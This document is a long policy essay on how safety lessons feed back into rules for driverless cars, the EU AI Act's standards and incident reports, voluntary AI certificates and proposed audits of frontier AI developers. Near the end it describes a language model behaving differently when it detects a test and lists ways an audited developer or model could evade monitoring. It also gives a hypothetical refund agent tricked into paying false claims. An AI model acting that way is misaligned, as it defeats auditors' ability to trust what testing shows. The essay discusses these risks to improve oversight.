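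Work on amendments has already begun. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed that the rules explicitly link findings from vehicles in service to corrective action and a review of the approval, which is the last step of the feedback loop. Japan raised a problem with an earlier step, the investigation. Some newer cars use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from recognising objects to deciding what to do, and investigators may struggle to find out why such a model made a mistake.

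### The Uber death and the safety-case standard

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Once the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops.

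The safety operator behind the wheel of Uber's car was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary. NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is still voluntary.

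Uber changed its software and procedures before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. In April 2020, the American standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a voluntary standard for the safety of autonomous products. Its main author was Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. The crash added to the demand for such a standard but was not the only reason for it, and safety cases were already common in industries such as offshore oil. UL 4600 is written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not directly address the inattentive operator.

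UL 4600 requires the maker to state its safety claims, give an argument for each one and support the argument with evidence. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test. Its long lists of hazards and common oversights help an independent assessor look for gaps. A poor assessor can still accept a weak argument, and no US federal rule requires makers to use the standard.

Its most useful idea for learning from experience is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that tests whether a claim in the safety case is still true. Suppose a maker claims that its cars enter a closed freeway lane at most once in ten million freeway miles. It argues that its maps mark planned closures and its cameras recognise cones and signs, and it offers simulator results as evidence. The indicator is how often its cars enter closed lanes on real roads.

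If the fleet drives two million freeway miles in a month, the claim predicts at most 0.2 entries. If the claim were true, the probability of three or more would be about one in 900. If that many occur, the maker should treat the claim as false, even if nobody was hurt. It has to find the faulty part of the argument, which might be a map that omits emergency closures, and restrict the cars until it has a new argument.

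An indicator can also warn of a problem before any car enters a closed lane, for example by counting how often cars detect cones only at the last moment. The European Commission has tested two possible indicators on records of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports how well each separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. Both scores are good, but software may make different mistakes than people do, so makers would need to check the indicators again on driverless cars.

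### Cruise's incomplete reports

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

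Cruise did not mention in its first reports under the Standing General Order that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 24 October the California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but that internet problems interfered and nobody described the dragging aloud.

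In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for submitting incomplete crash reports. Two months later Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

These penalties gave other companies a strong reason to report honestly, but NHTSA did not respond with stricter reporting rules. Its 2025 amendment dropped the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes, which had been in force when Cruise filed its first report. In 2026 the agency refused to require verification, arguing that checks would delay reports and that it does not rely entirely on what companies tell it. Checks could delay an initial report, but NHTSA could avoid this by requiring companies to hand over a car's recordings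 separately, soon after any serious injury. Those recordings would have revealed the dragging.

### Waymo's recalls

In May 2025 Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, recalled 1,212 cars because their software could fail to avoid gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had begun investigating such collisions a year earlier. Waymo had finished updating the fleet in December 2024, so the recall formally recorded a fix that the cars already had.

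The next correction was less successful. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo finished installing new software on 17 November and filed a recall in December. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, so the fix clearly did not solve the problem. It may still have helped, because the period after the update was much longer and people were probably watching more closely by then.

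The pattern was similar with construction zones. By June 2026 Waymo had recalled thousands of cars after several drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Three cars later entered construction closures on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

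The DMV barred Waymo from California freeways on 11 November 2026. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that the incursions had continued despite earlier corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 site had involved no collisions or injuries, then paused its freeway service in other states. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

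On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had reportedly installed the update for directed traffic, but the remedy for closed lanes was still in development, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

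California's permit was useful because it let the DMV keep the cars off freeways before anyone had a fix. The recall for closed lanes identified the defect but did not by itself stop the cars from driving in the conditions that exposed it.

### Fixes to one fleet and changes to shared rules

In each of these cases the company changed its own cars or began work on a fix, but the lessons rarely became requirements for anyone else.

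| Failure | Correction to the fleet | Change to a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | New software and procedures before road tests resumed in December 2018 | UL 4600 in April 2020, voluntary and only partly a response to the crash |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Recall of 950 cars in November 2023 | No tightening of the federal reporting order |
| Waymo, barriers | Update by December 2024, recall in May 2025 | No new federal standard |
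| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Update in November 2025, recall in December, NHTSA inquiry in November 2026 | No new federal standard |
| Waymo, freeway closures, 2026 | One recall by June and another in November, with the later remedy unfinished | Voluntary federal guidance under discussion |

A recall binds only the company that files it. Another company's cars might misread a closed lane as Waymo's did, but the recall does not require that company to test them. NHTSA opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 July 2026. Possible topics include work zones, emergency responders and safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and that the guidance will be voluntary. The UN rules are more likely to create binding requirements, at least outside the United States.

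### What 270 million miles can show

In November 2026 Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo's recalls don't mean that its cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

Waymo compares the crashes it reports to NHTSA with police records of human crashes in the same cities. Its researchers adjust the human figures for where in each city the cars drive, and for injuries missing from police records. The second adjustment favours Waymo by raising the human rate, but leaving it out would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report even alleged injuries. If police records missed a third of human injury crashes, the 82% reduction would be about 73% without the adjustment. This adjustment alone is therefore unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage.

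Waymo employees wrote the main studies, including one of 56.7 million miles published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The insurer Swiss Re provided a partial outside check in a 2024 study it wrote with Waymo staff. The study compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers, and found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo. Outsiders can count the crashes themselves in NHTSA's public data, but they have to get the mileage from Waymo because the agency doesn't collect it.

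Even an accurate average can hide a specific defect. A driverless car can cause far fewer injuries overall than a human driver and still endanger road workers or children getting off a bus. Waymo reported no collisions from its cars passing school buses or entering closed lanes, so those failures did not affect the 82% figure.

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the record gives a much less precise estimate of their rate. At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by the end of 2025, both after another vehicle ran into the Waymo. If nobody had died in 270 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the death rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the 2013 American average of 1.09. With two deaths, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3, and the limit rises to 2.3, more than twice the average.

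Leaving out the two deaths would bias the comparison, even though Waymo may have caused neither, because the national average also includes drivers who were not at fault. The average covers rural roads and freeways as well, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. The 270 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Even if all those miles counted equally, Waymo would need a total of about 580 million miles with no third death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below the 2013 average.

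## Harmonised standards and incident reports under the EU AI Act

Unlike the American federal rules for driverless cars, the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires an assessment before sale as well as monitoring and incident reports afterwards. Its main technical requirements are for "high-risk" systems. The Estonian standards body EVS gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples. The Act describes these requirements only in broad terms and relies on standards for the detail. The first of those standards gained legal effect in October 2026, and the high-risk requirements will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

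### From a legal duty to a technical standard

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy. A developer cannot test for that until someone decides how to measure accuracy and how much is enough. Other articles set similarly broad requirements for risk management, training data, record-keeping, information for users and human oversight.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations, to turn these duties into harmonised standards in ten areas, including data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. The two bodies had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

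JTC 21 writes a draft, and the national bodies collect public comments on it in a stage called the enquiry. Normally they then hold a formal vote. The Commission checks whether the finished standard reflects the law and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets the cited standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that doubts this has to disprove it. A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, may ignore the standard but then has to show compliance another way.

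In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission says it checks that a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests are reproducible. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that fails these checks, but it cannot rewrite the technical content.

### Most providers will assess themselves

The Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. Who carries it out depends on the type of system.

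| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied cited standards or equivalent Commission rules. Otherwise an outside assessor |
| Systems in seven other listed areas: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections | The provider |
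| AI in products that already have EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the existing law requires, often an outside assessor for riskier products |

The outside assessor is usually a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has designated for the task. Its certificate lasts at most four years for the listed areas and five for products. A provider that assesses its own hiring system produces only a declaration.

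Late standards affect who checks a biometric system as well as how it is checked. Until the Commission has cited standards for all the requirements, or issued rules of its own, a maker of facial recognition cannot choose to assess its own system. The provider of a hiring system assesses its own system with or without standards, but without them it has less guidance on what to check.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. However, if a system continues to learn in use, the provider can describe the expected changes and include them in the first assessment, much as the FDA allows for medical devices.

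### A missed deadline and a postponed law

The Commission first requested the standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 missed it. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the EU presentation to national officials, said this was because the subject was new and technically complex, agreement among so many interests took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. According to the European Commission, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

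A revised request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, when most high-risk duties were due to start. By September 2025, JTC 21 expected to deliver its first standards in the second half of 2026, so companies would have had almost no time to apply them.

At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its enquiry, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

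EN 18286, the standard on quality management, was further ahead. The text for public comment is dated October 2025. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard apparently did not skip its vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's entry on the October decision lists no other standard, so most of the ten areas still lack one that carries the presumption of conformity. The first citation came almost three years and five months after the first request.

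By then the EU had also changed the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, attributes the change partly to the delayed standards and partly to national authorities and assessment systems that were not ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

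*EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that duties for the eight listed areas will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in products with their own safety laws will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The amending law also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer of the systems inside such products will count as high-risk. In future, the Commission must request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together, so that a manufacturer can follow one set.

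The postponement also affects which systems will ever have to comply. A system in one of the listed areas that is on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring system released before the December 2027 date for years without its provider having to meet the new requirements. Most AI providers update their products often, which should bring many of those products under the rules, but the exemption gives providers a reason to keep changes small.

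### What EN 18286 requires and what it leaves unmeasured

EN 18286 is a management-system standard. CEN's October 2025 draft of it defines quality as compliance with everything the Act requires of providers. A provider must identify the rules that apply to it, write a strategy for meeting them, assign responsibilities and make sure its staff are competent. It must plan each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement, with procedures for tests, data, suppliers and changes. After sale, it must monitor the system, report serious incidents and correct anything that does not conform. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system might affect.

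A company that has decided in advance who reads complaints and who can stop sales is more likely to act on bad news. The draft also defines a complaint broadly, as any statement that a system breaks the rules or has caused harm. A provider therefore cannot easily dismiss a complaint by saying the sender misused the product, as Simplicity's customer service did when parents complained about its cribs.

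Like other management-system standards, EN 18286 sets no performance level for the product. Two providers of hiring systems could both pass an assessment even if one system wrongly rejected twice as many qualified applicants as the other. The Commission has requested separate standards on accuracy, robustness and data, where performance measurements fit more naturally. Even those may specify how to measure an error rate without setting an acceptable one, because a rate that is tolerable for sorting job applications would be far too high for controlling a power grid.

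A provider that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption of compliance only for quality management, which Article 17 covers, and not for the accuracy or fairness of its system. There is some legal doubt even about Article 17, because the European Commission's revised request describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, although the Commission's later statements treat it as available for quality management too. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, could not serve the same purpose, because it has different aims and a different concept of risk.

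### Monitoring and serious incidents

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, and to use it to check that the systems still comply with the Act. The data may come from deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the systems, or from other sources. This monitoring is well suited to detecting failures that no single user would notice, which adverse-event reports on medical AI tend to miss. Each provider must have a written monitoring plan, but the article doesn't specify what to measure or the threshold at which the provider must act, so these decisions are largely left to the plan.

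Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents, which the Act defines as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of the outcomes below. Reporting deadlines count from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

| Outcome | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
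| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment | 15 days |
| A breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if it is a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries |

These deadlines are outer limits, and the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first. The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. That authority must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days. Orrick explains that under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office receives the reports for some systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from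 the same company.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers some harms that the American rules for driverless cars leave out, such as a breach of someone's rights in which nobody is physically hurt. Near misses do not count, because the incident must have led to one of the listed outcomes. Evidence about near misses stays in the provider's own monitoring records unless an authority asks for it.

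Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they are unlikely to produce many compulsory reports before December 2027.

### A hiring system that rejects disabled applicants

A hypothetical company sells software that reads job applications and decides who gets an interview. The company trained it on past hiring decisions, and it learned to mark down gaps in employment. Disabled applicants have more of these gaps because of illness. The software invites only 20% of disabled applicants to interview, compared with 30% of equally qualified applicants who aren't disabled.

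Suppose an employer uses software to screen 400 applications, 40 of them from disabled people. It interviews eight of the 40 and 108 of the other 360. Even if the software treated everyone alike, chance alone would lead to eight or fewer disabled applicants being interviewed about one time in eight, so the employer has little reason to suspect a fault. The rejected applicants know even less, because they cannot see anyone else's result.

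The provider has 50 such customers. Together they interviewed 400 of 2,000 disabled applicants (20%) and 5,400 of 18,000 others (30%), a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. At the higher rate, another 200 disabled people would have been interviewed. The best argument for Article 72 is that only someone with the combined data could discover this.

To detect bias against disabled applicants, the provider of a hiring system needs to know which applicants were disabled, but EU privacy law restricts the use of health data. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extend this permission to deployers, such as employers, but only where it is strictly necessary and with safeguards. The amendments do not require anyone to check for bias, and an employer that has never asked applicants about disability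 will have no such data to send the provider.

If the provider does find the gap on 1 March 2028, it must decide whether this is a serious incident. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination against disabled people at work, but an employer may defend a practice that serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A cautious provider would report at once. Another might argue that no breach has occurred until a court finds one, which could take years. NHTSA avoids this problem by requiring carmakers to report alleged crashes before they have verified them.

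If the provider accepts that it has a serious incident and all its customers are in one country, it must report by 16 March. If the customers are in three countries, the problem may count as a widespread infringement, which the provider must report by 3 March. The market surveillance authority informs the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body, and notifies the Commission. Meanwhile, the provider investigates, but it may not change the software in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities.

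The provider then has to correct the software, withdraw it or disable it. For example, it might remove employment gaps from the scoring and retrain the model. If this is a substantial modification, the new version needs another assessment. The provider again carries this out itself, even though it missed the problem the first time, but an authority can check its work.

None of this helps the 200 people who missed an interview unless someone tells them what happened. They can complain to an authority or sue the employer, but most would not know they had grounds.

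### How a report could reach the standards committee

A competitor's software may have learned to mark down the same gaps. To protect the applicants it screens as well, a standard has to address the problem. For instance, JTC 21 might require every provider of a hiring system to compare interview rates for disabled and other applicants.

Incident reports under Article 73 go to national authorities, bodies that protect fundamental rights and the Commission. The article does not require any of them to pass a report or a summary to JTC 21. The Act does not require anyone to publish the reports either, so the committee's members cannot simply look them up.

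Lessons from incidents could still reach the standards indirectly. The Commission receives the reports that national authorities pass on, and seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers and advisers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. These officials could describe a pattern of failures at a meeting, or the Commission could write the lesson into a new standardisation request. A national government or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard that does not satisfy the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Providers' own engineers sit on the committee and could share their experience, although they have little reason to describe their employer's failures to competitors.

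All of these depend on someone choosing to act. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators gave the job of screening events to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Commission is the obvious institution to do the same for AI, since it has the reports and can attend the meetings of JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards. If it published a yearly summary without company names, JTC 21 could learn which tests were missing, and most commercial secrets would still be protected.

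When a standard skips its formal vote, JTC 21 is supposed to start on the next version immediately after publication. For standards published around the end of 2026, this work would start about a year before compulsory incident reporting can begin. The committee could therefore finish much of the second version with comments from the enquiry but no incident reports.

### Speed and consensus

CEN-CENELEC defend the October 2025 measures as an exceptional and temporary way to balance speed with inclusiveness. Working groups still see each draft before the enquiry, and anyone can comment through a national body. Delay also does harm, because late standards leave small companies to guess what the law requires. Lawmakers have already responded to the delay by postponing protections for job applicants and others by 16 months. A usable first version with known gaps may do more good than a better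 one two years later.

A comment can be correct and still not change the standard. If an expert on disability points out during the enquiry that a fairness test ignores employment gaps, the national bodies can approve the standard anyway and leave the comment for later. Once the Commission cites the standard, a provider who passes the flawed test is presumed to comply with the law unless authorities prove otherwise. The Commission's own review gives some protection, but a dozen officials cannot replace everyone else who might notice a fault.

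The postponement has also weakened the case for haste. In October 2025 the high-risk duties were ten months away. They are now due more than a year after the standards' target date. Companies need much of that time to change their systems, but JTC 21 could still have spent a few extra months on comments about safety or discrimination and left editorial comments for the next version.

### Who can see and influence the standards

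The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Unlike other EU law, they are written by private organisations whose work is largely closed to the public. The committee's inclusiveness newsletter, which is meant to widen participation, says that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and refers readers to their national standards bodies (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025)).

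On 16 July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It said a few large companies dominated the standards work, and it wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' employers, any consultants' clients, and the minutes of meetings. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission (Anjinho, 2025), she observed that standards bodies face discretionary choices as well as technical ones. One such choice would be how much interview rates may differ between groups before a hiring system fails a fairness test, because no measurement can settle it.

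The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it did not know most of the experts' employers and could see only which national body had appointed each person on the committee's online platform. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because a count of experts does not show who writes the text or has time for every meeting, and an independent consultant may have an AI company as a client.

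The Commission also argued that industry has much of the necessary expertise and will be the main user of the standards. Both points are true, but they are also reasons for readers to know which companies took part. There is better evidence that other groups have had some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning. The EU helps to pay for such participation, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, but those sums cover standards on every subject.

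The law on access to documents about harmonised standards is unsettled. In March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that have legal effect. The Commission maintains that drafts and minutes have no such effect, and that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the public interest might extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

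The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration by the Commission. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open. The announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), put the request for openness in its headline. The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to follow her suggestions, and the Commission has limited power over private standards bodies.

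Publishing minutes could make experts less frank. Publishing a list of participants and their employers would carry much less of that risk. It would reveal no draft text or trade secrets, and outsiders could use it to check the claim that more than half of the experts come from outside industry.

### The case for common specifications

The Commission can also write its own technical rules, called common specifications, under Article 41 of the Act. Following them creates the same presumption of compliance as following a cited standard. As adopted in 2024, the article sets two conditions. First, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request for a standard, missed the deadline, or produced standards that do not fit the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. Second, no cited standard may already cover the requirement or be expected within a reasonable time.

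The first condition is probably met for any standard that JTC 21 has not delivered by August 2026. The second is harder to judge because the committee says more standards are nearly ready. In February 2026 the European Commission said it was not planning common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance would help companies that want to comply, but it would not create a presumption of conformity.

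The attraction of common specifications is accountability, because the Commission answers to Parliament and the courts and its documents fall under EU access rules. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that EU law should not rely on standards to define fundamental rights or ethical values. On that view, public authorities should decide how unequal a hiring system's results may be and leave JTC 21 to decide how to measure that inequality.

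However, the Commission has far fewer specialists than the committee, and companies that helped to write a standard are more likely to understand and use it. A full set of common specifications might also be ready no sooner than the standards it was meant to replace. A shorter set would be more realistic, and could list the groups whose results every provider of a hiring system must compare and how large a gap requires an explanation. The Commission could also use incident reports directly to revise these binding rules, because it would both receive the reports and write the specifications.

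## Voluntary certificates and outside audits for AI

The EU's duties for high-risk AI will not apply before December 2027, but AI companies already advertise voluntary certificates. A certificate may mean that an auditor examined a company's procedures or that a test team attacked one of its products. Neither kind shows whether the most capable models could contribute to a catastrophe, which is the hardest question about them. Several groups therefore want outside auditors to examine frontier developers directly.

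### Three schemes and a refund agent

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent (a model that can operate other software) to answer customers and pay refunds. The agent's supplier switches to a newer model, and the agent then begins to pay anyone who claims a manager promised them a refund.

The supplier might hold a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard published in December 2023. To earn it, a company assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, then goes through a list of 38 controls and justifies leaving any out. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records. In this case, the auditor would look for a procedure for approving new models and evidence that staff followed it. Like the European standard EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 sets no performance level, so the auditor doesn't have to test whether someone can trick the agent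 into paying a refund.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the certifiers. It builds on the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, which bar those bodies from selling advice on such systems, and adds requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI and how much time an audit should take. Some certificates are older than these rules. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025.

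AIUC-1 is closer to a product certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Outside testers attack the agent and check whether it gives harmful answers, invents facts or misuses its tools. An auditor also reviews the supplier's controls, including plans for handling security breaches and harmful outputs.

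AI Verify is a testing framework and a set of free software tools that the Singapore government launched as a pilot in May 2022. Companies can use it to test their own systems for qualities such as fairness and robustness, and to complete a checklist about their processes. The resulting report has no pass mark. A company that publishes it is at most making a declaration, in the international vocabulary.

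| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | How an organisation manages AI | An AI agent and the controls around it | An AI system that its owner chooses |
| Tests | Documents, records and interviews | Attacks on the agent and a review of controls | Software tests and a process checklist |
| Assessor | A certifier, normally an accredited one | An auditor approved by the scheme's owner, plus outside testers | The company itself, or a tester it hires |
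| Duration | Three years, with yearly surveillance | One year, with new tests at least every three months | No certificate, so no expiry |
| After a model update | The company follows its own change procedure | The next round of tests covers the new version | The company decides whether to test again |
| How incidents can revise it | ISO reviews its standards at least every five years | The owner updates the standard quarterly | The AI Verify Foundation updates the tools |
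| Examples of uptake | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | ElevenLabs (voice software), UiPath (office automation) | 17 organisations that deploy AI joined a 2025 testing pilot |

In the refund example, the supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would stay valid if staff had followed the procedure for approving the new model. AIUC-1 testers might not examine the model for up to three months, and they would find the fault only if they tried that trick. Even a clean result would be modest evidence, because if 1,000 fraudulent requests all failed, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that received 20,000 such requests a month could still pay 60 of them, and more once the successful wording spread.

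None of the three schemes has a public channel like the FDA's database of device reports, where the people who write the tests could learn of one supplier's failure. AIUC-1 can change fastest, because a single company owns it and revises it every quarter. That company has mixed incentives. An insurer that pays for failures benefits from strict tests, as the nuclear industry's insurer does, but a start-up also needs customers who can pass them.

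### Proposals to audit frontier developers

Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote independent audits of the leading AI companies. Kahn (2026) reported its launch on 15 January in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) published a detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, the same month. Under the proposal, auditors with secure access to confidential information would check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

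The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm inside a developer's network before release, and an auditor learns little from one model's good test result about who can steal it or who may overrule a safety decision. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much a reader can conclude from an audit. They stress that the costs are very uncertain.

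| Level | Evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks of tests, with heavy reliance on the company's statements | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of direct evidence, including repeats of the company's own tests | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
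| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, with access to every model and all relevant staff | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | New methods of evasion and compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might say that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company had followed its own release rules, after checking that the tested model was the one customers were using. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it suggested that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4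 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

The higher levels deal with what Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in a Lawfare interview, call the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. A language model can also behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody at the company intended it to. Giving auditors more access to documents would not solve this problem, because the company's own test results could be wrong for the same reason.

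Audit conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed. Auditors would revisit a company's governance at intervals, review new models and serious incidents as they occurred, and use software to monitor behaviour that can change daily. Letting conclusions lapse this way is better than setting a fixed expiry date, but it works only if the auditor learns of the change. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

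Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that could benefit from it, including METR, the testing company UL Solutions and the company that owns AIUC-1. Their call for more audits therefore deserves scrutiny, although people with experience of the work are also best placed to describe its limits. The estimated costs are small for a frontier developer. Giving auditors access and finding enough qualified ones are likely to be harder.

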